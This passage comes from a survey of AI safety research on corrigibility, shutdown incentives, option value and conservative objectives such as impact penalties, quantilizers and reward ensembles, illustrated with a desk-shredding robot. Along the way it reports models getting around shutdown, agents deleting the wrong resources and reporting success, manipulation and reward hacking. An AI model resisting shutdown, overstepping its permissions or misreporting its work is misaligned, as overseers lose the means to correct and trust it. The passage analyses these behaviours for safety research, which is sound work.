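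The remedy is to let people say that they can't rank two options. The team proved that deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the alternatives by any of the person's aims. This is weaker than the original theorem, in which deferring was the single best choice. When the aims conflict, the robot may have no best action.

### Conditions for good shutdown behavior

In the off-switch game, the robot can't talk the human out of pressing the switch. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, allow for this with the example of a chatbot that someone has trained to keep users talking. The chatbot could manipulate a user into continuing, or open a new window when told to stop. Carey and Everitt set three conditions for good behavior:

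- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the human asks it to.
- *Vigilance*: the agent makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- *Caution*: shutting down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than some neutral level. Otherwise an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

An agent that meets all three conditions leaves the human at or above the neutral level on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks for shutdown and the agent obeys, so the human does at least as well as if the agent always shut down. Because the agent is cautious, always shutting down would be acceptable.

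The desk robot doesn't meet every condition. If its owner makes mistakes 20 percent of the time, the robot has a reason to obey every veto, and leaving papers on the desk does no harm. But the owner sometimes lets the robot shred papers they need, so the vigilance condition isn't met.

Maximizing the human's reward doesn't guarantee obedience either. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates a user into saying the opposite of what they want, infers from this what they really want, and then does it. The user gets the right result even though the chatbot disobeys every instruction. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the same behavior would harm them. A reward-uncertain agent's objective doesn't rule out this strategy.

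Carey and Everitt proved that an agent in an assistance game shuts down whenever it should, but only under demanding conditions. The agent must know the person's values by the time it decides, know everything the person has observed, and have control over its own shutdown. The person must also never ask for shutdown unnecessarily. An agent with a wrong prior may ignore correction altogether, as Carey showed in earlier counterexamples.

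Carey and Everitt's own solution lets an agent maximize any reward, including a fixed one, as long as it meets the three conditions. This is guaranteed to work if some policy satisfies all three. But two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, are defined in terms of the human's true utility, which designers don't know how to write down. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans and penalizing it for large or irreversible effects.

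### Making a fixed-objective agent stop

Designers can also change a fixed-objective agent's reward so that it accepts shutdown. One method, *utility indifference*, compensates the agent for whatever it loses when someone stops it. If the desk robot got a reward of 1 for every veto, it would score waiting and shredding equally. It would then have no reason to disable or protect the veto, so it might let the button break. Carey and Everitt note that such an agent may also build other agents that don't accept shutdown. A later version of the method fixes this problem but gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

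Another method is to reward obedience directly, but the reward may be too small. If the desk robot gets 5 for obeying a stop command and 1 for each desk it clears, it gains more by ignoring the command when more than five desks are left. Benavoli and colleagues' second paper shows that no finite reward is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite reward also fails, because the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing a task from a bad one. They propose a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks options first by compliance with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties.

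Nayebi also uses a ranking of this kind in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), where a small set of specified utilities guarantees corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out, this approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want. So uncertainty is necessary for deference only if the agent's sole reason to defer is that it expects a better result.

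An agent that puts obedience first will also obey mistaken commands, including the toddler's. But it doesn't need an accurate prior or a model of human error to accept a stop command. In the desk example, if the owner's vetoes were always right, a fixed-objective robot that always obeyed them would earn 0.9 per pile, as much as the uncertain robot. If the owner were wrong half the time, the obedient robot would earn 0.2, while the uncertain robot would ignore the vetoes and earn 0.4.

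*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions how strongly agents with fixed goals would resist shutdown. The usual argument is that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that an agent can have several goals, one of which might be respect for what people want. An agent can also prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop when asked, like a dog that drops something it would rather eat.

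The evidence from language models is mixed. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared.

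## Avoiding irreversible actions

Stopping an AI only helps if it hasn't already done something that nobody can undo. Russell expects reward-uncertain agents to avoid such actions when they don't know what people value. Here, an action is *irreversible* if it removes options whose worth the agent may learn later. Shredding papers is irreversible because it removes the option of keeping them, while leaving them on the desk usually lets the agent shred them later.

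### Option value

In the 1970s, two economics papers showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose irreversible options too often, even if they don't dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve land or develop it permanently when nobody yet knew what preservation would be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

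Planners who keep a forest can still build a road there later if the forest turns out to be worth little, but once they build the road, they can't bring back a forest that turns out to have been valuable. The OECD describes the resulting *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when planners are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and they have a chance to learn more by waiting.

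Let $U$ be the value of an irreversible action, with 0 for not taking it. Deciding now is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. Finding out $U$ first and then deciding is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, before subtracting anything for the delay. The option value is the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) \ge 0.$$

This is also the robot's incentive to defer to a perfectly rational human in the off-switch game, since in both cases somebody finds out whether $U$ is positive before the action goes ahead. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) derived the corresponding rule for business investment, that a firm should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information.

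An agent with a fixed objective can also have a reason to wait, but only to learn more about the facts, not about its objective. The closest parallel in economics to reward uncertainty is uncertainty about what people will want in the future. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that this uncertainty can be a powerful motive for conservation.

### Waiting a week

In the invented desk example, suppose the robot can't ask the owner anything but can wait a week, which lowers the payoff by 0.2. The owner needs one pile in ten. If the owner will show during that week whether this pile is needed, the robot can then shred it only if it's waste. Waiting is therefore worth $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, while shredding now is worth 0.4, so the robot waits.

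If the week will bring no information, shredding will still have an expected value of 0.4 at the end of it. Waiting is then worth only 0.2, so the robot shreds immediately. It is just as unsure in both cases, and the papers are just as hard to replace. Uncertainty about the objective therefore protects irreplaceable things only if the agent also expects to learn.

Most situations fall in between. If the owner will show what they want with probability $q$, waiting a week is worth $0.2 + 0.5q$, which beats shredding when $q$ is above 40 percent. If $q$ is 50 percent every week, the robot does best to keep waiting until it finds out, which is worth 0.5 on average. A robot that doesn't know $q$ will treat each week without an answer as evidence that the owner won't show what they want, and may eventually shred the papers.

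The fixed-objective robot assigns a reward of 1 to a clear desk now and 0.8 to a clear desk next week, so it shreds right away. It still does so when given the correct average reward, because the values are then 0.4 now and 0.2 next week.

Arrow and Fisher's result also assumes that information arrives with time, whatever the decision maker does, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. But an AI can often learn by acting. Suppose the desk holds eleven identical piles, which are either all needed or all waste, with a 30 percent chance that they are needed. The owner will react only to finding a pile shredded. The robot would leave a single pile alone, because shredding it would lose 0.8 on average. With eleven, it does better to shred one and see how the owner reacts. It expects to lose 0.8 on the first pile, but it can then shred the other ten only if they are waste, which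 is worth an average of 0.7 per pile, for a net expected gain of 6.2.

Uncertainty about its reward can therefore give a robot a reason to do something irreversible. The uncertain robot still does much better than the fixed-objective robot, which shreds all eleven piles and loses 8.8 on average, but an owner who needed the first pile loses it.

The argument for waiting is also less general when a decision maker can take only part of an irreversible action, such as developing a tenth of a valley. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people strongly prefer their benefits to stay steady over time.

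### Option value in assistance games

The pie-baking assistant described earlier keeps its options open by making the crust first and leaving the filling for later. An appendix to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* connects such behavior with impact penalties, which lower a fixed-objective agent's reward when it changes the world too much.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) made the connection precise in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In their assistance game, a person reveals the true reward at a random time, and the agent can neither learn about it earlier nor affect when it is revealed. They proved that the value of the agent's behavior until then has two parts: the average reward it collects in the meantime, and how well it can do once it knows the true reward, averaged over the possible true rewards.

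If the person has the same chance $q$ of revealing the reward at every step, the agent's best behavior before that moment is to maximize

$$R'(s) = (1-q)\,\bar R(s) + q\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*(s; R)\big],$$

with later rewards discounted by an extra factor of $1-q$. Here $\bar R$ is the average reward, and $V^*(s; R)$ is the most an agent could earn from state $s$ if it knew that $R$ was the true reward. The second term gives the agent a reason to stay in states from which it could serve many different goals. As $q$ approaches zero, that term disappears and the agent just pursues the average, like the desk robot that shreds because it expects to learn nothing.

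$R'$ is an ordinary reward function, so a designer who could calculate it could give it to a fixed-objective agent. That agent would be as careful as the uncertain one to keep its options open, but it would go on maximizing $R'$ even after the person gave it the answer. The designer would also need the same list of possible rewards and their probabilities that the uncertain agent needs.

Turner and colleagues tested an impact penalty in two small grid worlds, scoring each agent as if it learned the true reward halfway through. In a world where the agent could push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out, the penalty improved the score for 78 percent of 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards. In a world where a person kept walking across the agent's path, it improved the score for only 49 percent. But the agents had fixed objectives both with and without the penalty, so the experiment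 isn't evidence about uncertain agents.

It also matters whose options the agent preserves. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent might keep its own options open by preventing people from correcting it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that rewarding an agent for its influence over the future can encourage it to interfere with what others do. For example, a desk robot with a crude reward for keeping papers available might stop its owner from shredding their own. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to do future tasks, in a way that removes this incentive. A robot that is uncertain about its reward and has a sensible model of humans wouldn't need this fix, because it would take the owner's shredding as evidence that the papers were waste.

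### Hard cases

The desk robot with a fixed reward of 1 for a clear desk shreds the papers immediately in every case below. A fairer comparison is between the uncertain robot and a fixed-objective robot whose designer gave it the correct average rewards.

Sometimes doing nothing is the irreversible choice. Suppose spilled coffee is spreading across the desk and will ruin the papers if the robot leaves them there, an expected loss of 0.5. The robot can move them to a shelf, which lowers the payoff by 0.2. If the owner will later show whether they need the papers, moving them is worth 0.7, so the uncertain robot moves them. The fixed-objective robot with the right averages shreds them for an expected payoff of 0.4. A robot with a rule of doing nothing when in doubt would let the coffee ruin them. The option value argument doesn't favor inaction by default, so an agent has to work out which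 options each choice would rule out.

An uncertain agent doesn't guard against a harm it considers impossible. If the uncertain robot's prior gives no chance that the owner needs the papers, it expects to learn nothing by waiting and shreds them, as either fixed-objective robot would. It may also shred them if it underestimates that chance. Waiting for the answer avoids a loss of 5 with probability $p$ and lowers the payoff by 0.2, so the robot waits only if it puts $p$ above 4 percent. A robot that estimates $p$ at 3 percent will shred right away even if the true value is 10 percent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* identifies a similar gap in inverse reward design, the method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that treats a written reward as evidence about the true one. The method assumes that the written reward is correct in the training environment, so it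 can't catch a harm the designer overlooked there.

If the owner will never reveal what they want, perhaps because they have left the company and nobody can trace them, the uncertain robot gains nothing by waiting. It therefore acts exactly as a robot would if its fixed objective were the average of the owner's possible objectives, weighted by probability.

A deadline can make waiting irreversible too. If a clear desk matters only for a visit this afternoon, waiting a week gives up the benefit, so the uncertain robot shreds now for an expected value of 0.4. If a clear desk would still be worth $x$ next week, and the delay did no other harm, waiting for the owner to show what they want would be worth $0.9x$, which is better than shredding now if $x$ is above about 0.44. The fixed-objective robot with the right averages shreds in either case, because nothing it observes while waiting would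 change its objective. The uncertain robot therefore does better than this fixed-objective robot only when the owner will reveal something in time and the uncertain robot's prior allows for answers that would change its decision.

### Do AI agents check first?

Language-model agents now delete files, cancel bookings and send money. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on matched pairs of scenarios, such as moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently. The models chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. Some of this difference may have had other causes, because 13 of the 24 pairs about reversibility or stakes also changed something else.

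All ten of those models asked the user less often when they had to do the task themselves with tools than when they were judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 percent of cases to 4.2 percent. *SEAM* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that operate computer screens, which often recognized a harm when asked about it and then confirmed the action anyway. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal workings indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. More information about what the user wants wouldn't fix such failures.

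Other failures look more like those of a fixed-objective agent. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash followed an instruction to delete everything in a documents folder. It also deleted an archive it had just made there, and reported success. OpenAI described a case in which a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI attributed such behavior partly to the model's assumption that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

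Newer models do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that both models are less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing uncertainty about what a user wants. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search result displays one reservation but includes a count of two matches. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead in more than half of their runs on tasks like this. The newest Claude and GPT models always looked at the second record and never went ahead. But when nothing hinted at a second record, they went ahead almost every time. Zhao and colleagues proved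 that an agent whose searches look the same for one match or two will go ahead without asking equally often in both cases. By their standard, an agent with such a search should ask every time.

They also gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to undo the action. Agents that had held back became more willing to act, as option value would predict. But 11 of the 12 that acted mentioned the doubt to the user in at most half of the runs where they acted. Being able to undo a cancellation doesn't help a user who doesn't know that the agent might have cancelled the wrong flight.

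An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a user's answer. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asks before permanently deleting a to-do file, and the user replies, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent then saves a note that this user prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts. It has treated human behavior as evidence, as Russell recommends, but has inferred a general preference from a remark about one small chore.

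Current systems guard against irreversible actions mostly with rules. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before every "always" action and has a language model judge the "maybe" actions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that undo correct work after a false accusation. Requiring the agent to cite evidence for each destructive command or get the user's confirmation reduced this overcorrection by about 72 percent. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy that developers can change, and the prompts in *SteerBench-Work* (2026) specify which kinds of action require human involvement.

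None of this shows that reward uncertainty makes an agent careful. Pochampally found that three models given an explicit written policy applied it with 97 to 100 percent accuracy, so an agent may check before deleting something simply because somebody told it to. A better test would keep the irreversible action the same and change only what the agent can expect to learn. An agent that took option value into account would wait if the user was due back in an hour, and would be more willing to proceed if the user was never going to comment. An agent with a rule against permanent deletion would act the same way in both cases.

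## Whether plain conservatism explains the benefits

The good behavior of reward-uncertain agents might come from *conservatism* rather than uncertainty. Conservatism is any decision rule that favors safe or low-impact actions over those with the highest expected reward. The best-known experiment on reward uncertainty doesn't settle whether conservatism alone is enough, because its robot was both uncertain and conservative.

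### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who writes a reward function with a particular training environment in mind. The robot treats this function as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of that environment.

A reward here is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps the robot takes on grass. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote and $w$ a candidate for the true weights. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts the robot produces in the training environment when it follows $\tilde w$. The observation model is

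$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi).$$

This is the Boltzmann model with reward functions as the options. A designer is more likely to write a function that makes the robot behave well in training, judged by the true weights, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer manages this. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

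where $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every function the designer could have written. An exact calculation would require the robot to plan its behavior under each of those functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two shortcuts. One takes a random sample of functions, and the other treats the robot's training behavior as if a person had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

Suppose the training environment contains no lava. The lava count is then zero whichever function the designer writes, so the weight on lava cancels out of the fraction. The robot's beliefs about lava stay at its prior, while its beliefs about grass and dirt move toward what the designer wrote.

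### Lavaland

In the lava experiment, the robot had to reach a target on grid maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The true reward favored reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava, but the imagined designer forgot that lava might exist.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried four versions. In the simplest, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but on the test maps one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The two harder versions had no lava feature. Each square produced 50 numbers, and the designer either fitted a reward directly to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain or first trained a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and targets.

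With ready-made features, the uncertain robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally tended to drive through it. The results were similar when the designer fitted the reward to the raw numbers. The classifier version was much harder for both robots, because the classifier had to assign lava to a familiar category and was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

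The score was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. This is a reasonable measure of safety, but a robot that never moved would have gotten a perfect score.

### What inference and caution each contributed

The inference alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximized its average reward would have given lava the average value under its prior. If that average were zero, the robot would have rated lava above grass and crossed lava whenever it was on the way.

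Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case. It drew sample weights $w_i$ from the posterior and chose the path $\xi$ that maximized

$$\sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(s).$$

This rule picks the worst sample separately at every step. The researchers also tried picking a single worst sample for the whole path. That was less robust, probably because one sample had to capture the worst case for every terrain at once.

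Caution alone would not have worked well either. A worst-case planner with only its prior would have treated dirt and grass as being as risky as lava, and would have had little reason to head for the target. The inference limited the robot's caution to what the designer hadn't considered. But a fixed-objective robot with a simple rule against unfamiliar terrain might have done as well, at least in the version with a feature for lava. The experiment compared the full method only with a literal reading of the reward, not with such a robot or with an uncertain robot that maximized expected reward.

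Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. In the invented desk example, suppose the designer adds 6 to every outcome in the "needed" column, so that shredding needed papers scores 1 and leaving them scores 6. The owner still prefers the same actions by the same margins, and a robot that maximizes expected reward behaves as before. But the worst score for shredding is now 1 and the worst for leaving is 0, so a robot that plans for the worst case shreds the papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points: the robot's starting position, its average behavior in training, and the range of paths open to it. Average training behavior worked best, but they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

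*Inverse Reward Design* suggests that using the posterior to ask the designer questions would be key, because its cautious robot would avoid unexpected good things as well as bad ones. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined caution with questions. The robot encounters maps in batches, asks a person which of several reward functions works best on each map, and plans cautiously while it is still learning. Liampas also tested a planner that had the same beliefs but maximized expected reward, a comparison missing from the Lavaland experiments. The cautious rules reduced the variance in reward along the robot's routes, as intended. Liampas lists "blindness to success" among the remaining problems.

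### Impact penalties

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, made a fixed-objective agent cautious by penalizing it for changing what it could achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some auxiliary rewards $R_i$ in addition to its main reward $R$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most it could collect of auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. The agent maximizes

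$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble anything a person wants. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve, so the damage can be detected even with random goals. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, and the true reward did not have to be among them.

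In one test, the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off switch. An agent that could plan ahead left the switch alone, because disabling it would have greatly changed what the agent could achieve compared with doing nothing. This worked only because the penalty counted gains in ability as well as losses. When Turner and colleagues penalized only losses, the agent disabled the switch.

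The *future-tasks penalty* in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* rewards an agent for remaining able to reach randomly chosen states after it finishes its current task. It improves on a simple bonus for avoiding irreversible actions, which fails when the task requires one. An agent loses that whole bonus once it breaks eggs for an omelette, so the bonus then gives it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

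The paper demonstrates this with a puzzle in which the agent collects two coins, which disappear when collected, and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places where the boxes get stuck. An agent with a bonus for reversibility caused two side effects per episode, the same as an agent with no bonus. The future-tasks agent caused none. An approximate version of the future-tasks agent, which can handle larger problems, averaged about 0.5 side effects on this puzzle and about 1 on a three-coin puzzle where the other agents caused 3.

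### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead proposed limiting how hard an agent optimizes. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top share $q$, for example the top 10 percent.

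This limits how much harm the agent can do on average, even when nobody has written down what counts as harm. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the base probability of an action and $c(a) \ge 0$ any cost it might have. The quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, so

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A top-10-percent quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution.

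Suppose the base distribution for the desk robot comes from an office assistant who shreds one such pile in twenty and leaves the rest. Shredding scores highest on the written reward, so it makes up half of the top 10 percent of actions, and the quantilizer shreds half the piles. If 10 percent of the piles are needed, the quantilizer's average true reward is 0.2 per pile, compared with 0.02 for the assistant. Its expected loss from shredding needed papers is 0.25 per pile, exactly 10 times the assistant's.

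The worst result is still a loss of 5, because quantilizers make harmful actions rarer without ruling them out. They also do badly in repeated games. If a harmful plan takes six unlikely steps and the agent quantilizes each one separately, the factor of 10 can apply at every step, which raises the limit on the plan's probability to a million times its base probability. Finally, someone has to supply a suitable base distribution.

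### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has a set of models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes just enough of the most probable models to cover a chosen share of the total probability, such as 95 percent, and follows the policy with the best worst case among them. It hands the decision to a mentor instead when it estimates that the mentor could exceed its own worst-case reward by a large enough margin, or when that worst-case reward is zero.

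Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. As the share approaches 100 percent, the probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time approaches zero. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, but a program of limited complexity must be able to recognize it from the agent's history.

The proof uses the fact that the set of models includes unpleasant variations on the truth. For every event of this kind, one model matches the real world exactly until the event occurs, and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against that model before the event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account. If $s$ is the share, $w$ the prior probability of the true model and $c$ the unpleasant model's prior probability relative to it, the chance of failure is at most

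$$\frac{1-s}{c\,w}.$$

This can require extreme pessimism. If $c$ and $w$ were both one in a thousand, keeping this limit at 1 percent would require models that cover all but one part in 100 million of the agent's probability. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make decisions for a long time before the agent takes over could raise $w$ considerably.

Despite its pessimism, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it consults the mentor falls toward zero. But the true model has to be in the agent's set of models, and the calculations are intractable for any large set. The theorem also protects only against events that have never happened before. Once the mentor has shredded one pile of papers, the theorem protects the next pile only if the robot can observe some difference between the two.

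Cohen and Hutter's agent is uncertain about the world, including which events bring reward, but it accepts the reward signal as its goal. It therefore asks for help without trying to work out what anyone wants.

### Reward ensembles in language-model training

Developers of language models face a practical version of the same problem. A language model trained to score well on a *reward model*, which is a learned model of human preferences, may exploit the reward model's errors. One defense is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Gopalan, 2024) describes training the same reward model ten times independently and finding that the ten versions disagreed noticeably about one harmless answer to a question about Superman.

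Developers can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula. Imagine an opponent who can shift probability toward lower rewards but pays more the further they shift it. If $\kappa$ sets the price, an answer with uncertain reward $r$ gets the score

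$$-\kappa \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big].$$

When $\kappa$ is very large, the score is the average reward. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest possible reward. If the uncertain reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\kappa)$.

A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives the formula without its two minus signs, which scores an uncertain answer *above* its average. So uncertainty about reward doesn't by itself make an agent cautious, and designers have to decide whether it should raise or lower an answer's score.

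Averaging the ensemble's scores gives a language model a single fixed reward, so any improvement comes from a better average. The other two rules add caution. In experiments that Hahami and colleagues review, cautious rules reduced reward hacking, although taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. The variance penalty is also hard to estimate, because with five reward models the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent of its true value.

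Shared mistakes are a more basic limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, considered $J$ reward models whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance only as much as 1.8 independent models would, and no number of models could reduce it more than two independent ones would. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models, and Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. If ten designers all forgot that papers can matter, all ten of their desk robots would score shredding at 1, and even the lowest score would favor it.

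*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that keeping a reasoning model close to its starting point in early training can make later reward hacking worse, when the model produces answers unlike those its reward models learned from. Developers often assume the opposite, that this conservative early training makes a model safer when it later trains on new answers.

None of these methods lets the language model ask a person about its reward when the ensemble disagrees, so they test caution but not the value of learning more. Afrin and Shihab cite a discouraging 2022 result about learning, in which Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's actual errors.

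### Four desk robots

The desk example lets us vary uncertainty and caution separately. As before, the owner needs 10 percent of the piles and answers questions truthfully, and each question reduces the payoff by 0.1. Any robot that uses probabilities has the correct ones.

| Robot | Average reward | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | 0.4 | −5 |
| Fixed objective, large impact penalty | 0 | 0 |
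| Uncertain, maximizes expected reward, can ask | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Uncertain, worst-case rule, can ask | 0 | 0 |

The penalized robot leaves every pile alone. A smaller penalty wouldn't make it shred only the waste, because shredding changes the desk just as much whether the papers are waste or needed. The robot shreds everything if the penalty is below 1 and nothing if it is above 1. It can't do better without information about which papers the owner needs.

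The worst-case robot could get this information by asking, but under its rule it again doesn't ask, because it might lose 0.1 by doing so. It therefore acts exactly like the penalized robot.

A milder form of caution doesn't have this effect. Under Hahami and colleagues' formula, leaving the papers always scores 0, and the other options score as follows:

| Degree of caution | Shred | Ask |
|---|---|---|
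| None ($\kappa$ very large) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mild ($\kappa = 10$) | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Strong ($\kappa = 1$) | −2.72 | 0.74 |
| Worst case ($\kappa$ near 0) | −5 | −0.1 |

Even the strongly cautious robot asks the owner, and it refuses to shred without an answer, whereas the robot with no caution would shred if the owner were unavailable. A robot can therefore be mildly or strongly cautious and still ask, and only a rule close to the pure worst-case rule prevents asking.

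The uncertain robot's worst loss isn't guaranteed to be small either. If only 1 percent of piles were needed, an uncertain robot that maximized expected reward would shred without asking, with an average result of 0.94 and a worst result of −5. The penalized robot's average and worst results would both still be 0, so someone who cared only about the worst result would prefer it.

### Which benefits caution explains

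Caution doesn't explain why an agent asks questions. An impact penalty gives the desk robot no reason to ask, since the answer would change neither its objective nor its penalty. Its designer could add a rule requiring it to ask the owner before any high-impact action and follow the answer. At $p = 0.1$, this robot would match the uncertain one, with an average of 0.8 and a worst result of −0.1. At $p = 0.01$, it would still ask and average 0.89, although acting without asking would average 0.94. An approval rule can therefore provide much of the benefit of asking, but that benefit comes from the owner's answer rather than the penalty.

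Caution explains more of an agent's deference to shutdown. Turner and colleagues' agent left its off switch alone because it was penalized for large changes, and disabling the switch would have been one. Their result came from a tiny grid world, but it shows that an agent can accept a stop command without treating it as evidence. The penalized agent differs from an uncertain one after the shutdown, because it will try the same thing again if someone restarts it with the same reward.

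Of the benefits, caution best explains the avoidance of irreversible actions. The impact penalties protected crates and vases without any evidence about what people wanted. Uncertainty adds selectivity, because an uncertain agent can act once it learns what the owner wants. The penalized desk robot would leave the papers alone even after the owner had told it to shred them.

Caution doesn't help an agent treat human behavior as evidence. In Shah and colleagues' tests, neither of the agents with built-in caution picked apples for Alice, because their penalties gave them no way to learn that she wanted any. A penalty addresses only the problem of avoiding harm, which is separate from working out how to help.

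### Baselines and wrong priors

Defenders of reward uncertainty can reply that designers have to specify impact penalties too. A penalty measures change relative to a *baseline*, a description of what would have happened otherwise, and every obvious choice of baseline causes problems.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, such an agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo the good it has done. In another test, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty.

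Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* rejects this baseline using a different example, in which an agent opens the front door to go to the store and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper returns to comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and leaves open how to choose a baseline where "doing nothing" has no clear meaning.

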